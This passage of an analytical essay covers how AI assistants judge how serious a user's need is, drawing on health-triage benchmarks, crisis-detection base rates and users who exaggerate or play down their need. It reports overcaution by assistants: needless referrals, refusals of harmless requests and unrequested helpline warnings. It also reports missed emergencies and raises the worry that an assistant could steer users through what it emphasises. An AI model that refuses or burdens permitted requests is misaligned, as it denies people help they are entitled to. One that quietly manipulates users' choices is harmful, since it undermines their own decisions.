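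An assistant that never overrules anyone can still influence them through what it puts first, which risks it mentions and how many alternatives it offers. A user who keeps seeing the same suggestion may eventually give in. Human and Watkins worry that systems with detailed knowledge of people's needs could manipulate them, for instance by persuading someone that she needs B rather than A. An assistant can reduce this danger by saying what it has assumed and why, since the scholars can't object to a judgement about their health if they don't know the assistant made one. It can also drop the subject when the user corrects it.

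The reply is hardest to apply to someone whose judgement may be impaired. Suppose the drinker has begun to shake, and he tells the assistant to stop going on about doctors and help him write an email to his boss. The assistant can't make him see a doctor, and if it refuses to help with anything else, he may leave. It could tell him once more that the shaking may be dangerous and how he can get help, then write the email and ask how he is feeling. That would respect his decision if he has understood the risk. But withdrawal can cause confusion, and the assistant may not be able to tell from his messages alone whether he has understood it.

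## How well assistants recognise serious need

The sorting procedure only works if an assistant can tell when a need is serious. Much of the research on this concerns health, where physicians can judge how soon a person ought to get care, a judgement called triage. An assistant under-triages someone if it recommends less urgent care than they need, and over-triages them if it recommends more urgent care.

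*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

### Emergencies that assistants miss

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions. A few days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written descriptions of patients for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Physicians had assigned each case to one or two of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers sent each description in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family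 had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

These levels measure urgency more than seriousness. One patient had a growing mole that might have been melanoma, a cancer that can kill. The physicians put this case at the second level because an appointment within weeks would be soon enough.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, so this rate can't be generalised to all emergencies. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the rest involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. According to the study's supplementary tables, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the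 body's main artery.

In the asthma case, the assistant often picked up the warning sign and then explained it away. It told one patient that his raised carbon dioxide was an early sign he wasn't breathing well enough, but added that he could still speak in full sentences. His speech showed only how he was at that moment. The seriousness of a need depends on what will happen if it isn't met, and someone who can talk normally now may be unable to breathe by tomorrow's appointment.

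### Recognising an emergency and saying so

Ramaswamy and colleagues required a one-letter recommendation and told ChatGPT Health to choose one even if it would normally ask questions first. Real users rarely do this. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format. The results for the four descriptions of emergencies were:

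| How the patient's message was written | How the model had to answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| In the original structured form | With a letter, after an explanation | 17% |
| As an ordinary message | In its own words | 50% |
| As an ordinary message | With a letter only | 21% |

The 17% doesn't refute the earlier 52%, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health and used only one of the 16 versions of each description. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four versions they used.

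The 50% is also less alarming than it looks, because every one of those replies told the patient to get care the same day, which the judges had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours". Of the replies in the models' own words, 60% also told the patient to go to the emergency department if something they were asked to check or report turned out to be true. A patient who answered might have got the right advice in the next message, though one who reads "see a doctor today" might wait for an afternoon appointment.

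Answering in its own words can also make a model's advice more urgent. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department only 4 times out of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option, but recommended it all 25 times when it answered in its own words.

The largest comparison of the two formats suggests that this asthma case was unusual. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 527 cases with a clear answer. Every model under-triaged more often and over-triaged less often in conversation than when picking an urgency level. Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged 7% of cases when picking a level and 26% in conversation. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, replies often began by suggesting a call to the doctor and mentioned the emergency department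 only further down.

Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged how urgent the conversational replies were. It agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, which was 73% of the time. Random mistakes wouldn't make the differences so one-sided, but GPT-4.1 could have exaggerated them if it consistently read polite advice as less urgent. If the result is right, some missed emergencies are failures of wording, and assistants could avoid them by putting the most urgent advice first.

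### Facts that users leave out

The patients in these tests describe their symptoms clearly, but real people often don't. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which users under-reported symptoms and misapplied correct advice. An assistant that hasn't been told a fact can still notice that it is missing.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health, includes some about whether to send people for emergency care. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses 453 of these, each of which most of the physicians put in the same category. They classed 139 as emergencies, 134 as non-emergencies, and 180 as dependent on further facts. OpenAI chose these conversations because they raised the question of emergency care, so the proportions in everyday use are probably very different.

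Hua and colleagues tested what models do when they lack the facts needed to recommend a level of care. They adapted 500 cases from medical conversations and questions, and revealed each patient's account in up to three stages. They then tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. At 74 of them, the right response was to ask for more information before recommending any level of care. The models did so only 19% of the time, or 33.5% when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor instead.

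One patient wrote only, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the patient to sit down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, suggested several harmless causes and finally asked some questions. All of it was relevant, but someone who is dizzy may not read as far as the questions. Hua and colleagues would prefer brief safety precautions followed by the questions. This order would also suit the man with shaking hands.

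Models still made errors at the last stage of each case, when they had everything the patient was going to say, so missing facts don't explain all their mistakes. On the part of the test that Hua and colleagues have published, models with the brief instruction were right 74% of the time at this stage, compared with 58% overall. The last stages also called for a different mix of responses, which may account for some of the improvement.

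The exact figures warrant caution for two reasons. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the replies, including its own. The researchers also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have affected 9% of them, especially those that left the recommendation until the end.

### Needless referrals and refusals

ChatGPT Health over-triaged patients who could safely have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses. It usually told them to see a doctor within weeks and never sent them to the emergency department. The harm was therefore mostly an unnecessary appointment, which can still cost someone a day's pay.

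It isn't always clear that a referral was needless. In the supplementary tables, 31 of the 83 came from one case, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. The physicians thought this was safe to monitor at home, but some doctors would probably want to see the patient. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians rate most of their 914 cases, and set aside 217 because the physicians disagreed too much. An assistant's cautious answer in a case like that isn't obviously a mistake.

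Hua and colleagues' results show how differently models balance the two errors. These figures are for models without the extra instruction:

| Model | Urgent cases it didn't treat as urgent | Other cases it treated as urgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini Pro | 45% | 3% |

Of the four models, the one that missed the fewest urgent cases also raised the most false alarms, while the one with the fewest false alarms missed nearly half of the urgent cases. Which model suits a user best depends on how bad a missed urgent case would be for them compared with a false alarm.

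A better model can reduce both errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 answers from each of three assistants to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its answers and over-triaged in 5.3%, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged in 13.3% and over-triaged in 7.3%. The difference in over-triage could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that ChatGPT missed fewer emergencies by referring more people unnecessarily.

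An assistant can also raise a false alarm by refusing a harmless request. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. These results come from the companies' own tests, and a refusal rate doesn't count milder false alarms, such as answering a novelist's question about a character's grief and then adding three paragraphs about helplines.

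### Recognising a suicidal crisis

ChatGPT can display a banner that says help is available and links to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 descriptions of people who had suicidal thoughts, in 16 versions each. The banner appeared for only four of the descriptions, and not in every version of those. One man had thought of a way to kill himself. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results, although the results made him no safer.

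The study describes the pattern as the reverse of what it should be, because the banner appeared more often for people who hadn't thought of a method. The supplementary tables support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people who had thought of a method (17%) and 25 of 128 responses to the others (20%). The study also calls the pattern "unpredictable", which seems more accurate.

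In every version of the man's case, ChatGPT Health told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable, so a missing banner doesn't show that it failed to recognise the crisis. Giving him the number of someone he could talk to that night would still have been better.

Companies test for such failures before and after they release a model. Anthropic tests with clearly concerning, clearly harmless and ambiguous messages to detect both missed crises and needless alarm. It reported that some of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5's responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse, and said it had largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions the models receive on its own website. Apps that other companies build on the same models may not include those instructions, so their users could get worse help.

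OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. An automated system scored these conversations. Clinicians who rated responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

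These scores measure whether a reply follows a company's policy. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* that they leave out what matters most, whether the reply helps the person. A reply can include a helpline number, as a policy requires, and still be so cold that the person closes the window.

### Why most alarms about rare crises are false

Even an accurate detector will usually be wrong when it looks for something rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1.5 in every 1,000 conversations involve a crisis. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations:

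- 1,500 involve a crisis, and the detector catches 1,425 of them;
- 998,500 don't, and it flags 9,985 of them.

It raises 11,410 alarms, of which 1,425 (about 12%) are correct. It wrongly flags only a small share of ordinary conversations, but there are so many of these that false alarms outnumber correct ones seven to one.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is also 1.5 in 1,000, but it counts people over a week, and most of what they write that week may be about other things. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same imaginary detector checked each message separately, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be right. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of weekly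 users and 0.01% of messages, so fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms about messages would be right.

The estimates are uncertain for the same reason, since OpenAI has to detect these conversations to count them. OpenAI says small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

The detector could improve by catching more crises or by raising fewer false alarms. If it caught 99% of crises instead of 95%, it would find another 60 people per million conversations, but only 13% of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations instead of 1%, it would find no more people in crisis, but 59% of its alarms would be correct.

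Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. For each person in crisis, seven people who aren't will get the same response, so its benefit to the person in crisis should be more than seven times its harm to any of the others. A kind question about how they are feeling easily passes this test. Sending the police to someone's home could be frightening or dangerous, so it would need much stronger evidence.

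The assistant can also get better evidence by asking. Suppose that after each alarm it asks whether the user is thinking about suicide, that 90% of those in crisis say yes, and that 5% of the others answer in a way that still sounds worrying. That would leave about 1,280 real cases and 500 false ones, so 72% of the remaining alarms would be right. But about 140 people in crisis would have said no. The assistant should therefore believe a "no" enough to continue the conversation, but still mention where the user can get help.

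Base rates also affect the results of the triage tests. In Hua and colleagues' test, 51 of the 269 stages were urgent. At the rates in the table above, about half of the cases that GPT-5.5 treated as urgent really were. If only one in 100 everyday health questions were urgent, and GPT-5.5 made errors at the same rates, that share would fall to about 4%. A test with many emergencies is useful for finding which ones a model misses, but it makes the model's warnings look more reliable than they would be in everyday use.

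### When saying "need" earns better help

The word "need" may be useful evidence that a request concerns a serious need, though far from conclusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 requests concern a serious need, and that the word appears in 40 of those and in 95 of the other 950. A request that contains the word then has about a 30% chance of being serious, compared with 5% for requests in general.

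Suppose users discover that an assistant takes more care when they say "need". Early chatbot users shared similar tips, such as telling the model that their job depended on the answer. If people with ordinary requests start to use the word as often as people in trouble, it will appear in 760 of the 950 ordinary requests. A request that contains it will then have a 5% chance of being serious, the same as any other, so the word will no longer help the assistant recognise serious need. If the assistant still takes more care when it sees the word, it will disadvantage people who don't know the trick or, like the farmworkers who almost always used imperatives, don't talk that way.

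Users' temptation to exaggerate their need depends on what help they get by doing so. A user who exaggerates when asking for help with a cover letter, and gets extra safety warnings, has no reason to do it again. Users have much more to gain if the assistant decides who gets through first to the two volunteers on a charity's night shift, and exaggerating there could also push someone else down the queue.

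One remedy is to give weight to the circumstances people describe rather than to the word "need". "I've got no money, I'm on foot and the hostel shuts at ten" gives the assistant much more information than "I really need a bed". People can invent circumstances too, but a false story often gets them less useful help. If a woman with a car says she is on foot, the assistant will list only the hostels she can walk to.

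Ramaswamy and colleagues' results suggest that this remedy works better for false alarms than for missed emergencies. Half of their descriptions gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other half added findings such as blood test results and temperature. Among patients who could have stayed at home, the extra findings reduced over-triage from 95% to 34%. In emergencies, under-triage was 56% with the findings and 47% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health made no errors when it had only the symptoms, but erred in 5 of 16 responses when it also had test results. Some of its explanations called the patient's potassium and kidney function reassuring, although neither removed the danger.

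The normal test results included when the crisis banner didn't appear were even less relevant. An assistant should therefore ask whether a detail changes the harm the person is likely to suffer. For example, being on foot matters if the nearest bed is five miles away, but a normal blood count doesn't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

An assistant that judges need by the circumstances people describe also favours those who describe them well. Hua and colleagues cite a national survey in which 36% of American adults had only basic health literacy or less. Someone who writes "chest feels funny" may be as ill as someone who lists every symptom and when it began, so the assistant may have to ask for the missing details.

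### People who play down their needs

Some people say less than they could because they don't want to make a fuss, or because somebody has told them it's nothing. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied the effect of such reassurance by adding statements in which friends or family played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a statement and 3.3% without one.

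This is weaker evidence than it seems that an assistant can be talked out of taking a need seriously. Of the 40 shifts between cases with and without these statements, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Nearly all the recommendations that shifted after such a statement were still acceptable to the physicians. In the clearer cases that needed care within two days or immediately, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13% of patients whose friends or family had played down the symptoms and 18% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test what happens when a relative insists that it's an emergency.

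The researchers tested statements about problems with insurance, transport or work, and found no significant effect on the level of care ChatGPT Health recommended. That is partly reassuring, because being unable to afford a doctor doesn't make an illness less urgent. But such problems should affect what the assistant suggests. A patient who needs care within two days but can't get to a clinic may need a home visit or a lift. The letter the researchers recorded doesn't show whether ChatGPT Health helped with that.

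When a user writes "it's probably just my asthma, I don't want to bother anyone", the assistant shouldn't take that as a diagnosis. It can say that worsening asthma sometimes needs emergency care, then ask for facts the user can report without judging how serious they are, such as how often they have used their inhaler and whether it helped. If the user has used it four times and is still wheezing, they shouldn't wait until tomorrow just because they can speak in full sentences.
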